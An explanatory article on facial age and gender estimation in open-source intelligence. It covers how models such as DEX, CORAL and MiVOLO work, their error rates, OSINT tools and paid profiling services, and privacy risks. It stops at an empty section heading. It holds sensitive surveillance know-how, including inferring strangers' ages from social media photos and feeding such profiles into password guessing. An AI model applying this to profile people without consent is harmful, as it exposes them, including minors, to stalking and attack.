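# Facial age and gender estimation in open-source intelligence: how it works, how accurate it is, and the privacy risks

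## What is facial age and gender estimation, and how does it differ from face recognition?

Facial age and gender estimation uses software to predict a person's age and whether they are male or female from a picture of their face. The software is nearly always a neural network, which developers train on large numbers of photographs of people whose age and gender they already know. Its most familiar use is in age checks, which websites and shops use to keep minors away from pornography, knives or alcohol, and customers know what the camera is for. Some investigators run the same kind of software on photos they find on social media, usually without the knowledge of the people in them. This is part of open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly obtainable information to answer a question about a person, group or event.

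### Open-source intelligence

Governments practised OSINT long before the internet. *Open source intelligence and AI* (Ghioni, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) describes how staff at the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service listened to Axis radio, translated it and looked for clues to the enemy's intentions. Today's material includes social media posts, satellite pictures, and the time and place a phone stores in an image file. Literature reviewed in the paper puts OSINT at 70 to 90 percent of all intelligence material, though the figure depends on what one counts.

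People disagree about what counts as OSINT. A 2006 US law defines it as intelligence that comes from publicly available information and meets a specific intelligence requirement. The definition in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) adds "commercially available information", meaning data for sale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports the scholar Hatfield's argument that the concept is incoherent because its only real criterion is that the information is not classified. This disagreement matters little here, since a photo on an open Instagram page falls under every definition.

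In "open-source intelligence" (OSINT), "open source" describes the information, not the software licence. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a handbook from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes between the two. Open-source software is code that anyone may inspect and change. Investigators often use it, but they can also do OSINT with closed commercial products.

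Walkow and Pöhn (2024), in *Systematically Searching for Identity-Related Information in the Internet with OSINT Tools*, follow a common division of the work into three stages:

- **Collection** gathers the raw material, such as the posts and photos of an account.
- **Analysis** picks out usable pieces, such as a place name in a text or the coordinates in an image file.
- **Knowledge extraction** infers something that the material does not state. Age and gender estimates belong here.

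The distinction between data analysis and knowledge extraction is not clear-cut. Walkow and Pöhn classify age and gender estimation as knowledge extraction when they describe their tool, but as data analysis when they demonstrate it.

*OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024) divides the process into four stages: discovery, verification, archiving and reporting. Unlike the three-stage scheme, it makes verification a separate stage, which matters when the item to verify is a machine's guess. Researchers have given verification little attention. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, counts 14 studies that cover collection, 12 that cover analysis and only 4 that cover human review.

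Many different groups use these methods. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list journalists who verify breaking news, human rights workers who document war crimes, and police who look for suspects or trafficking victims. Volunteers also take part through groups such as Bellingcat, because it is easy to start. According to *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), corporate security teams search open sources for traces of hackers and malicious software. Academic researchers build and test the tools, and private individuals can use them to find out what can be learned online about themselves or someone else.

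Attackers use the same methods. Walkow and Pöhn built their tool to help people find their own exposed data, but acknowledge that an attacker could use its output to guess passwords or write convincing fake messages. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) also lists stalking, harassment and impersonation as abuses.

### Four operations on one photo

People often use "facial recognition" to mean several different things that software can do with a face. To see how they differ, suppose Lena, who is 34, posts a holiday photo of herself on a beach with her father Tomas, who is 61, and her nephew Emil, who is 16.

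Face detection returns three rectangles, each marking where a face is in the picture, often with a confidence score for whether the rectangle contains a face. It returns no information about the people. The other operations normally start from these rectangles.

Attribute estimation takes one face and returns properties of it. For this photo, it might return "38, female", "58, male" and "18, male". The output contains no names, and the software needs no other pictures of Lena or her family.

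Face recognition compares faces in one of two ways. In a one-to-one check, the software scores how similar two pictures are, such as Lena's face from the beach and the portrait on a company website, and reports a match if the score clears a chosen threshold. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a single unknown face with a whole collection and returns the closest candidates. A face search engine does this with pictures from the web. Unlike a one-to-one check, a search can put a name to a stranger. Given Tomas's face, for example, a face search engine might return a bowling club's page with his name in the caption.

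Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that age estimation differs from face recognition. Developers train an age estimator on photos labelled with ages, and a recognition system on pairs of photos labelled with identities. Recognition also requires an earlier picture from a passport, phone or database, whereas an age estimator needs only the current picture, which the operator can delete afterwards. A recognition system should ignore whatever changes in a face and rely on what stays fixed, while an age estimator has to measure something that changes.

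An estimator on its own does not identify anyone. This gives people real protection at a shop counter, but much less in OSINT, because the investigator often knows whose account the photo came from. Walkow and Pöhn's demonstration begins with a username. Their tool downloads the account's pictures, and when the user runs the estimator on one of them, the tool shows the results on a chart beside the picture. The results are therefore linked to a known account without any face recognition.

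### Which age, and which gender?

A person's true age is the time since birth. Apparent age is how old the person looks in a particular picture, or roughly what a group of strangers would guess. Developers may train an estimator on true ages, but it estimates age from appearance alone.

Hanaoka and colleagues ran six commercial age estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has taken one every day since 2000, almost always in a similar pose. All six algorithms overestimated his age, and very few pictures gave an underestimate. The error was around five years and often persisted from his early twenties to his early forties. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why. Something in Kalina's looks may raise the estimates, or the algorithms may respond to something outside the face.

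Apparent age also changes from moment to moment. In a second trial, the same algorithms processed a one-minute phone video of Patrick Grother, who co-wrote the report. The estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

A gender classifier outputs perceived gender, typically as one of two options. Perceived gender is the category an observer assigns from appearance, using cues such as hair, a beard, make-up or the shape of the jaw. It differs from sex, which refers to bodily characteristics and is usually listed in official records, and from gender identity, which is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. A classifier cannot detect gender identity, and it can also be wrong about a person's sex.

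Technical writing often blurs the terms "sex" and "gender". Walkow and Pöhn, for example, say that their models return "sex/gender" without distinguishing the two. The choice of term affects what counts as an error, because a tester has to compare the output with some label. If the label comes from a government file, the software is marked wrong when it returns "female" for a trans woman whose papers say "male". Age estimates do not have this problem, since they can be checked against a date of birth. Age errors also vary in size, whereas a two-way gender label is either right or wrong. For someone who is neither a man nor a woman, neither label describes their identity.

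### Pretrained models

Training an estimator from scratch takes a large set of reliably labeled face photos, a lot of computing power and some expertise. Using one takes almost none of this, because developers share pretrained models, which are networks that someone else has already trained. A pretrained model comes as a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with that file and a little supporting code can give it a photo and get an estimate.

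Walkow and Pöhn added age and gender estimation to their tool using two ready-made models in the format of Caffe, an older framework for neural networks. They ran the models through OpenCV, a free library for image processing, and did not need a collection of labelled faces.

The software also doesn't need special hardware. The six algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested are commercial prototypes, not free downloads, but they give a sense of the computing resources required. Each took up less than a gigabyte with its supporting files. On a single core of a server processor, the fastest took about 27 milliseconds per photo and the slowest about 268, or roughly 135,000 and 13,000 photos an hour.

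Somebody who has no labelled photos to train on usually has none to test on either, so they cannot measure how often the model is wrong on the kind of picture they have. They have to rely on other people's error figures, which come from different photos.

### Mean absolute error

The usual figure for age is the mean absolute error (MAE): the average size, in years, of the gap between estimated and true age. For N faces, with true ages a₁ to a_N and estimated ages â₁ to â_N, the formula is

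MAE = (|â₁ − a₁| + … + |â_N − a_N|) / N

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. In the beach photo, the software estimated 38 for Lena, who is 34; 58 for Tomas, who is 61; and 18 for Emil, who is 16. The gaps are 4, 3 and 2 years, so the MAE is (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 3 years.

Without the absolute value bars, Tomas's underestimate would cancel part of the other two errors, giving (4 − 3 + 2) / 3 = 1 year. This is the mean error, which shows whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate age.

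MAE is an average, so individual estimates can miss by much more. Two perfect estimates and one that misses by 9 years give an MAE of 3 years. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 test had an MAE of 4.3 years on about six million visa photos and came within five years of the true age 67 percent of the time. On the same photos, the best algorithm in the 2024 report had an MAE of 3.1 years.

The average also doesn't show which errors matter. Emil's estimate is the most accurate of the three, but it is the only one that classifies a minor as an adult. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn against using MAE to judge a system meant to identify who is over an age limit.

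### What "public" means

OHCHR defines open source information as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. Information on a site that requires a login still counts if anyone may register. The definition does not depend on what the people in the material wanted. OHCHR notes that a growing volume of online data is public without its owners' consent because somebody hacked it, leaked it or posted it without permission. Such data is still open source in the technical sense, though legal and ethical limits may apply to how an investigator uses it.

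Calling the beach photo "public" can obscure who agreed to what. Lena chose to post it, Tomas may have agreed, and Emil may not know the post exists. Nobody asked any of them whether software could estimate their ages. The estimates are also new information, since the post gave no ages.

Walkow and Pöhn tried their tool on Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, whose age is public knowledge. They plan to test it on more private individuals, who they say are typically unaware of the outside effects of their posts. An estimate might be the only figure a searcher can find for such a person's age.

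Anyone who looks at the beach photo will form an impression of the three people's ages, and it is fair to say that people who post pictures accept this from one viewer looking at one picture. It is harder to argue that they accept a program that can process 13,000 photos an hour and store each result beside a name.

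## How does a neural network turn a face into an age and a gender?

To return "38, female" for Lena's face in the beach photo, a program first finds the face, crops it, turns it upright and resizes it. It then passes the pixels through a neural network that outputs a few numbers. Developers have tried several ways of converting those numbers into an age, and the choice affects how large the errors are.

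### From photo to face crop

*DEX* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) describes the early stages in detail. The paper's age estimator, also called DEX, short for "Deep EXpectation", won a 2015 competition on apparent age with 115 registered teams. It runs a face detector on the photo and on copies rotated in 5-degree steps up to 60 degrees either way, plus quarter turns and upside down. It keeps the rotation with the highest detector score, which brings a tilted head upright. It then widens the rectangle around the face by 40 percent of the face's size on every side, because including some surroundings improved the estimates, and squeezes the result to 256 × 256 pixels.

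Many other systems align a face by locating landmarks such as the eyes and the tip of the nose, which is more precise when it works. *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016), a longer paper on the same system, reports that landmark detectors failed on about 5 percent of the competition's photos, compared with about 1 percent for the system's rotation method.

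Mistakes at this stage matter because the network returns an age for any pixels it receives. When DEX's detector finds no face, the software treats the whole picture as the face. Rothe and colleagues list missing a face and mistaking a background face for the main one among the leading causes of bad estimates.

The KDnuggets tutorial *Predict Age and Gender Using Convolutional Neural Network and OpenCV* contains a small error in the line of code that crops the face. The line uses the height of the rectangle around the face where it should use the rectangle's horizontal position, so the crop usually starts in the wrong place. The program still prints an age range and a gender. The tutorial describes the results as "Not very accurate" but does not mention the cropping error.

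### Levi and Hassner's network

The tutorial uses a network from Levi and Hassner's *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). It is small and inaccurate by current standards, but simple enough to follow from end to end. Levi and Hassner trained two copies, one for age and one for gender. Each takes as input a crop of 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

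The first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter is a grid of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the pixel values, w₁ to wₙ the weights, and b a constant also set by training. A 3 × 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle, 1 on the right, and b = 0 outputs 0 on an even patch of skin, because the products cancel. At the edge of an eyebrow, with dark pixels of value 40 on the left and skin of value 160 on the right, it outputs 3 × 160 − 3 × 40 = 360. The filter therefore detects vertical edges. Training sets such weights, so nobody writes them by hand.

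Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can combine edges into larger shapes such as the corner of an eye. After each convolutional layer, a step called max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the grid. The full sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What it applies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 96 filters of 7 × 7 | 96 grids of 28 × 28 |
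| Second convolutional layer | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 256 grids of 14 × 14 |
| Third convolutional layer | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 384 grids of 7 × 7 |
| Two fully connected layers | 512 weighted sums each | 512 numbers |
| Output layer | one weighted sum per class | 8 scores for age, or 2 for gender |

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so information from the forehead and the chin can come together. The last step, softmax, turns the scores z₁ to z₈ into probabilities o₁ to o₈:

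oᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₈))

With only three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to 1, and tools usually report the class with the highest probability. The gender network works the same way with two classes. It has no output for "cannot tell", and a tool that prints only the more probable label will print "female" whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

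Training starts from random weights. For each photo, the training software computes a loss, −log(o), where o is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when o is 0.9, and 2.3 when o is 0.1. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

Levi and Hassner trained their network on Adience, a collection of 26,580 photos of 2,284 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the photos into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The network picked the exact age class for 50.7 percent of the photos and came within one class for 84.7 percent, compared with 45.1 and 79.5 percent for the best earlier method on the same photos. It picked the labelled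 gender for 86.8 percent.

"Within one class" is a loose standard, however. The four youngest classes are 0–2, 4–6, 8–13 and 15–20, and the four oldest are 25–32, 38–43, 48–53 and 60 or over. For a woman of 28, estimates of 15–20 and 38–43 therefore both count as within one class.

The classes also omit 22 ages below 60: 3, 7, 14, 21 to 24, 33 to 37, 44 to 47 and 54 to 59. Lena, who is 34, falls between 25–32 and 38–43, so whichever of the eight classes the network returns for her will be wrong. Emil, who is 16, belongs to the 15–20 class, which includes both minors and adults. The KDnuggets code also labels the third class 8–12, although the tutorial's text gives 8–13, so a 13-year-old whom the network classifies correctly gets the wrong label.

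Levi and Hassner put the trained weights online in the Caffe format, which Walkow and Pöhn's OSINT tool also uses for its models. The download page offers the software "as is", with no guarantee that it suits any particular use.

### The floor under broad classes

Broad classes limit accuracy even for a network that always picks the right one. Suppose a class covers w years, people's ages spread evenly across it, and the software turns the class into a single age by taking the midpoint. The error then ranges from 0 at the midpoint to w/2 at either edge, so

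average error = w/4, largest error = w/2

Eight equal age classes from 0 to 100 would each cover 12.5 years, giving an average error of about 3.1 years and a largest error of 6.25. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the expected error from eight classes at about 6 years, but that is the largest error, not the average.

Real classes are uneven, which can increase the error. If the top class runs from 60 to 100, as in the KDnuggets code, its midpoint is 80, so Tomas, who is 61, gets an estimate 19 years too high even when he is classified correctly. Emil's class has a midpoint of 17.5, an error of 1.5 years. The closest midpoint to Lena's age is 28.5, an error of 5.5 years. The lowest possible MAE for these three people is (19 + 1.5 + 5.5) / 3, or 8.7 years.

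Ren and colleagues ran four downloadable models with eight or nine age classes, which had an average MAE of 15.0 years. Ten networks that output an age directly averaged 8.5 years. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the classes. The 3-year floor is too small to explain the gap on its own, but broad classes also make each wrong choice produce a larger error. For example, choosing 60–100 instead of 48–53 moves the midpoint by almost 30 years. The models also differed in their training photos, which may explain some of the gap.

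*MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) raises another objection, that the loss used to train a classifier ignores how far a wrong age class is from the correct one. If the network gives Tomas's correct class a probability of 0.3, the loss is −log(0.3) whether the remaining 0.7 is on 48–53, a near miss, or on 0–2, which is absurd.

### DEX and the expected value

DEX keeps classification but uses 101 classes, one for each year from 0 to 100. It then averages over them instead of picking the most probable one. The estimate is the expected value

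E = 0 × o₀ + 1 × o₁ + … + 100 × o₁₀₀

where o₀ to o₁₀₀ are the softmax probabilities. If the network gives 0.2 to age 25, 0.5 to age 30 and 0.3 to age 40, the estimate is 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 years. Picking the top class would give 30.

The average can be an age to which the network gave no probability, as it is here. If the network split its probability equally between 20 and 60, the average would be 40, which looks like any other estimate of 40. Rothe and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also indicate confidence, which a single output number cannot. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 5.6 years in the first example and 20 years in the second. A tool that stores only the final age discards this information.

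The network inside DEX is VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers and uses 3 × 3 filters throughout. Rothe and colleagues started from a version that other researchers had trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and trained it further on 260,282 photos of celebrities from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia. They worked out each person's age from the date of birth and the year of the photo. Some of these ages are wrong, for example because film stills may date from well before a film's release. The last round of training used the competition's photos, whose age labels were averages of at least ten people's guesses.

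On the competition's validation photos, the expected value gave an MAE of 3.22 years, the top class 3.35, and a version with a single output for age 3.53. Without training on the celebrity photos, the single output did better than the expected value, with an MAE of 5.01 years compared with 6.08. A likely reason is that the competition supplied only 2,476 training photos, or about 25 for each of 101 classes. The expected value was therefore more accurate only when there were plenty of labelled faces to train on.

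Rothe and colleagues later varied the number of classes, which shows how far averaging can lower the floor. These are their errors for classes of equal width, with the celebrity photos included and a newly initialised output layer:

| Number of classes | MAE, top class (years) | MAE, expected value (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.94 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 3.55 |
| 25 | 3.56 | 3.31 |
| 50 | 3.46 | 3.35 |
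| 101 | 3.64 | 3.44 |

Ten classes with averaging do almost as well as 101, which surprised Rothe and colleagues. Averaging helps because a face near the border between two classes tends to get some probability in each. If two classes centred at 25 and 35 each get a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 30, which neither class could give alone. The w/4 floor therefore applies to software that picks a single class, as the KDnuggets code does with Levi and Hassner's eight probabilities. Retrained on Adience with the same eight classes, DEX raised the exact score to 64.0 percent and the score within one class to 96.6 percent.

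Rothe and colleagues also tested which parts of the picture matter by covering one strip at a time and measuring the error again. Covering the eyes raised the error most, followed by covering the strip between the bottom of the nose and the upper lip. Horizontal strips raised the error more than vertical ones, probably because a vertical strip usually leaves the matching part of the other half of the face visible.

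### Direct regression and ordinal methods

The most obvious design skips classes altogether. In direct regression, the last layer has one output, and that number is the age. If h₁ to hₙ are the values from the layer before, then

â = b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ

and training minimises the squared error (â − a)², where a is the true age. This loss does take distance into account, but squaring gives large misses a great deal of weight. A miss of 3 years contributes 9 and a miss of 30 years contributes 900, so a few odd photos or wrong labels can push the weights around. Rothe and colleagues found such training relatively unstable for this reason.

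Ordinal methods use the order of the ages without treating age estimation as the prediction of a single number. In *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019) prefer these methods because ageing is not uniform. It mainly changes the shape of the face in childhood and the texture of the skin in adulthood, so a year does not correspond to a fixed amount of visible change.

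The basic version, which Niu and colleagues published in 2016, replaces one question with many yes-or-no questions. For K possible ages r₁ to r_K, the network has K − 1 outputs, and output k estimates whether the person is older than r_k. Let f_k be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimated age is then r_q, with

q = 1 + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_(K−1)

One collection that Cao and colleagues used covers ages 16 to 70, so there are 55 ages and 54 outputs. If the answers are yes from "older than 16" through "older than 57" and no after that, there are 42 yeses, so q = 43. The 43rd age on the list is 58.

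Since each output has its own weights, the answers can contradict each other. The network might return yes for "older than 30" and no for "older than 20", and the sum would still produce an age. Cao and colleagues' method, CORAL, prevents this by computing one score g for the face and adding a different constant b_k for each question:

P(older than r_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b_k)))

If g is 2 and the constants for 20, 30 and 40 are 1, −1 and −3, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, so the answers are yes, yes and no. The probabilities fall from each age to the next as long as the constants do. Cao and colleagues proved that training leads to constants in decreasing order, because if two neighbouring constants were the wrong way round, setting one equal to the other would lower the loss.

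The price is that all the questions share one score, although the signs that separate a child of 5 from one of 10 are not those that separate 50 from 60. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) makes this general point about CORAL, that shared weights may limit what the network can express, and describes an alternative called CORN. There, each output f_k is the probability that the person is older than r_k, given that they are older than the age before it. Multiplying the outputs gives

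P(older than r_k) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

Each factor is at most 1, so the product cannot rise from one age to the next. For example, outputs of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 give products of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.30.

CORAL made smaller errors than the 2016 method when Cao and colleagues used the same underlying network for both. It is less clear whether ordinal outputs beat plain regression in general. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh list an MAE of 5.39 years for CORAL and 4.23 for their own regression model on one common set of faces, but their model also used a newer kind of network. Ren and colleagues cite a comparison by Paplham and Franc, who found that face alignment and training data often matter more than architecture.

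### MiVOLO adds the body

Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's main model, MiVOLO, returns to regression and uses two crops of each person, one of the face and one of the body. A detector finds all the faces and bodies in a photo, and an algorithm matches each face to its body. Where people overlap, the software blanks out everyone except the person being cropped, so if Tomas has an arm around Lena, his arm should not appear in her crop. It then pads both crops into squares so that scaling them to 224 × 224 pixels preserves their proportions.

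MiVOLO is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. Each crop becomes 28 × 28 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and the network represents every patch by 192 numbers. A step called cross-attention then brings information from the body into the face patches. From face patch i the network computes a vector qᵢ, and from each body patch j two vectors, kⱼ and vⱼ. The standard formula is

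new information for patch i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The weight αᵢⱼ is large when qᵢ and kⱼ point in similar directions, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The network also applies the same operation in the other direction, from face to body. It then merges the two sets of patches, processes them further and outputs three numbers, two for gender and one for age.

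The age output is on a scale from 0 to 1, because Kuprashevich and Tolstykh rescale the training ages:

scaled age = (age − youngest) / (oldest − youngest)

If the training ages ran from 0 to 95, an output of 0.4 would mean 38 years. The age loss is a weighted squared error, (1/N) Σ w(aᵢ)(âᵢ − aᵢ)², where w(aᵢ) compensates for how common each age is in the training set. Gender has a separate loss, −[g log p + (1 − g) log(1 − p)], where p is the probability of one gender and g is 1 if the label is that gender and 0 otherwise. In the face-only model that MiVOLO starts from, learning both tasks together slightly improved the age estimates in most tests.

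During MiVOLO's training, the software randomly hid the face in half of the cases where it had a usable body crop. As a result, MiVOLO also works on people whose faces are covered or turned away. On Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's own test set, the mean absolute error was 3.99 years with face and body, 4.09 with the face alone and 7.41 with the body alone. Gender accuracy was 97.4, 96.7 and 93.6 percent, in the same order. The age labels in this set come from crowd workers' guesses, so the errors are measured against apparent age.

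Ren and colleagues credit MiVOLO's good results to its transformer design, its use of the body and its large private training set. In Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's tests, using the body seems to reduce the error by only about a tenth of a year when the face is visible. Training data made a much larger difference. The version they trained on celebrity photos and released with the paper had an MAE of 5.33 years on the same test. The private training photos resembled the test photos, which probably explains part of the difference.

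### Asking a vision-language model

All of these networks learned from faces with age labels and can only estimate age. A vision-language model (VLM), by contrast, takes a photo and a written request and answers in text. Ren and colleagues used the prompt "Estimate the age of the person in this photograph" and asked for only a single whole number. Researchers call this zero-shot use because nobody first trains the model on labelled examples of the task.

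A VLM turns the photo into a series of vectors and processes them along with the words of the prompt. It then produces its answer piece by piece, each piece being a token, such as a word or a digit. The probability of an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

P(answer) = P(t₁ | photo, prompt) × P(t₂ | photo, prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | photo, prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Ren and colleagues used the setting that picks the most probable token each time. To give an age of 38, a model that writes numbers digit by digit would pick "3" and then "8". This procedure doesn't average over ages as DEX does, and the user gets a number without any measure of spread.

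Explanations of how a general-purpose VLM learns to estimate age are partly guesswork. Ren and colleagues suggest that its training data includes huge numbers of pictures with captions containing words that indicate age, such as "toddler" and "grandmother". A VLM can also use other things in the picture, such as a school uniform. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs sometimes recall the age of a person they recognise, correctly or not, instead of judging the face. The paper builds on earlier evidence that a language model's internal values at the last token of the prompt encode which task it is to perform. In effect, the prompt selects the task, as the choice of output layer does in a specialised network.

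This flexibility requires a far larger network. The VLMs that Imgrund and colleagues compared had 4 to 31 billion learned weights, while a CNN had 12 million and a MiVOLO had 27 million. According to Ren and colleagues, specialised models take 10 to 50 milliseconds per photo, and VLMs that run on a provider's servers take 1 to 5 seconds. In their comparison, the VLMs nevertheless made smaller errors than almost all the specialised models.

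The wording of the prompt strongly affects the results, according to *VLAgeBench* (2026), a test of VLMs on age estimation. Ren and colleagues tried only one wording, and it would not work on the beach photo because "the person in this photograph" could be Lena, Tomas or Emil. The user would have to describe which one they mean or crop the faces first.

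## How are these models used in open-source intelligence work?

Investigators run age and gender models on social media photos to learn about one person, advertisers to learn about an audience, and social scientists to learn about a whole population. Walkow and Pöhn's framework is a good place to start because they describe each part of it.

### Walkow and Pöhn's framework

Walkow and Pöhn built their framework to help people defend themselves against attackers. Many people base passwords on their own lives, so personal details online help attackers guess them. Walkow and Pöhn cite a survey by the password company LastPass in which 92 percent of people knew that reusing passwords was risky, yet 65 percent always or mostly did so. A systematic search can show people what an attacker would find, so that they can delete posts or change passwords in time.

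The framework has a graphical interface. The user enters something they know about a person, such as a name, an email address or a username, which appears as a node, or point, in a graph. The user then selects the node and runs a module on it. The module adds its results as new nodes, and the user can run more modules on those. For example, a user can start with a username, find a set of photos, and get an estimated age from one of them.

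Some modules are crawlers, which visit social media pages and copy the text, images and videos they find. Others read the coordinates stored in image files, or pick out the names of people and places in posts. A module called "gender age detection" handles faces. It converts a picture into a "blob", the array of pixel values that the models take as input, and uses OpenCV to pass it through the two Caffe models. Other modules use the findings to list likely passwords and draft messages.

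In the demonstration on Olaf Scholz, 19 pictures from his Instagram page appeared as nodes. Walkow and Pöhn ran the age and gender module on one of them, and the module added two nodes with the results. They did not analyse the other 18, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the estimates would agree across photos of the same man.

It shows that the module runs, but Walkow and Pöhn give no accuracy figure and do not compare the estimate with Scholz's real age. They compare the framework with two established OSINT tools, Maltego and SpiderFoot, but only on finding accounts and email addresses. They planned to try the framework on private individuals and to study its success rate with users, but the paper includes neither.

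They also don't name the weights they used. Levi and Hassner's networks are a plausible guess, because they are also a pair of Caffe models and tutorials such as the one on KDnuggets run them through OpenCV, but other age and gender models exist in the same format. If the guess is right, the correct result for Scholz would be the top age class, 60 and over, because he was 64 when the tweets in the demonstration appeared in autumn 2022.

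### Automated profiles and paid services

*Automated Target Profiling* (Soler, Dawson and Colina, 2025) describes a tool that automates more of the work. The user enters the addresses of a person's social media profiles, the software collects the data, and GPT-4o writes a report. A vision model checks whether the profile pictures contain a person. DeepFace, a free library that can recognise faces and estimate attributes, then selects the profile owner's face based on the other data collected.

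Soler and colleagues do not explain how this selection works. The software may compare DeepFace's estimates with what the profile says. If the beach photo were Lena's profile picture and her profile gave her age as 34, "38, female" would fit better than "58, male" or "18, male". This comparison would fail for a picture of Lena with a friend of her own age.

The finished report lists the person's race, full name, date of birth and education. Soler and colleagues describe all of these as publicly accessible, but few people state their race on a profile, so the software probably inferred some of the details. Unless the report marks which ones, a reader cannot tell whether a date of birth was stated or guessed. Soler and colleagues did not test the tool's accuracy, and they call for more work on accuracy standards and ethics.

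Customers can pay for these estimates instead of building their own tool. Scrape Creators' *How to Get the Estimated Age & Gender of a Social Media Creator* advertises a service that takes the address of a profile and returns an age range, a gender and a confidence score for the gender. The company copies the profile picture and sends it to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. It markets the results for influencer research, advertising and demographic analysis. Its only evidence of accuracy is a photo of its founder, Adrian Horning, taken when he was 32, for which the service returned a range of 27 to 35.

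One correct answer is very weak evidence of how often the service is right. As the example shows, the service estimates a person's age on the day of the photo, and many people keep the same profile picture for years. The company's sample code also reads only the first face in Amazon's response, so for a picture of two people it may return the wrong person's age.

Profile pictures that show no face or several people are common on some platforms. Zhong, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Wearing Many (Social) Hats*, studied people who had linked their social media accounts on About.me, a site for personal web pages. On LinkedIn, 90 percent of their profile pictures showed one person, compared with fewer than 60 percent on Facebook and Instagram. About 15 percent of the Facebook pictures showed several people, and up to 40 percent of pictures on Facebook and Instagram showed no face.

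These models are cheap to use. A similar service charges $109 a month for a million requests, according to oanor's *Face Detection API* page.

Some large companies have left this market, however. Zhong and colleagues could still get both age and gender estimates from Microsoft, but when *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared the available services, Microsoft did not offer gender recognition and IBM had discontinued its product. Amazon and Clarifai still provided both estimates. The comparison excluded Face++, a Chinese service, partly because it keeps images indefinitely, which is a privacy risk for people whose pictures are uploaded by strangers.

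### Investigation platforms and face search

Software for professional investigators offers the same estimates as an extra. Cogniware, which sells face recognition software to the Czech police, lists "Age, gender, and emotion estimation" among its functions, but the list doesn't show whether the police use the age estimates. The company says it won an open competition with a score of 98.74 percent, but this score is for face recognition. On FindFace's face recognition server, an administrator has to switch the estimates on, according to the documentation page *Gender, Age and Emotions Recognition*. The page's sample response, from 2017, gives a single age, 26, instead of a range.

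Once software has stored such estimates, users can search by them. *FaceTracer*, a research project at Columbia University, let users search 3.1 million faces by describing a face instead of uploading one. Its software labelled every face in advance with attributes such as gender and age, so searches were almost instantaneous because they looked only through the labels.

An age and gender filter could reduce 10,000 faces from public photos of an event to the few hundred that appear to be men between 55 and 65, but its mistakes are hard to notice. If the software estimates that a man in that age range is 48, he won't appear in the results, and the investigator has no reason to think anyone is missing. A wrong estimate shown beside a photo is easier to catch because the investigator can compare it with the face.

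OSINT practitioners mostly use faces to identify people, except in child-abuse investigations, where police have to find minors in large collections of images. *Facial Recognition*, a guide from the OSINT software vendor Social Links, describes four stages, from gathering pictures to matching faces across platforms and reviewing the matches. It does not mention age or gender estimation.

GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a case in which an identity search helped. Several US and UK media outlets had published a photo of a man in uniform and wrongly named him as a retired Russian general. Fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack searched for his face in PimEyes, a face search engine, and found no match. But PimEyes did identify two other people in the photo, and the fact-checkers investigated further.

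Bellingcat warns that a PimEyes match is never enough to establish that two pictures show the same person. In AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*, Aric Toler of Bellingcat explains that he checks matches by looking at moles, ear lobes, freckles, scars and the context. Apparent age is much less distinctive than these details, since millions of people look about 60. An age estimate can therefore count against a match, for example if a search for Tomas returns a recent photo of a man who looks 25, but it can hardly confirm one.

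### Research on social media users

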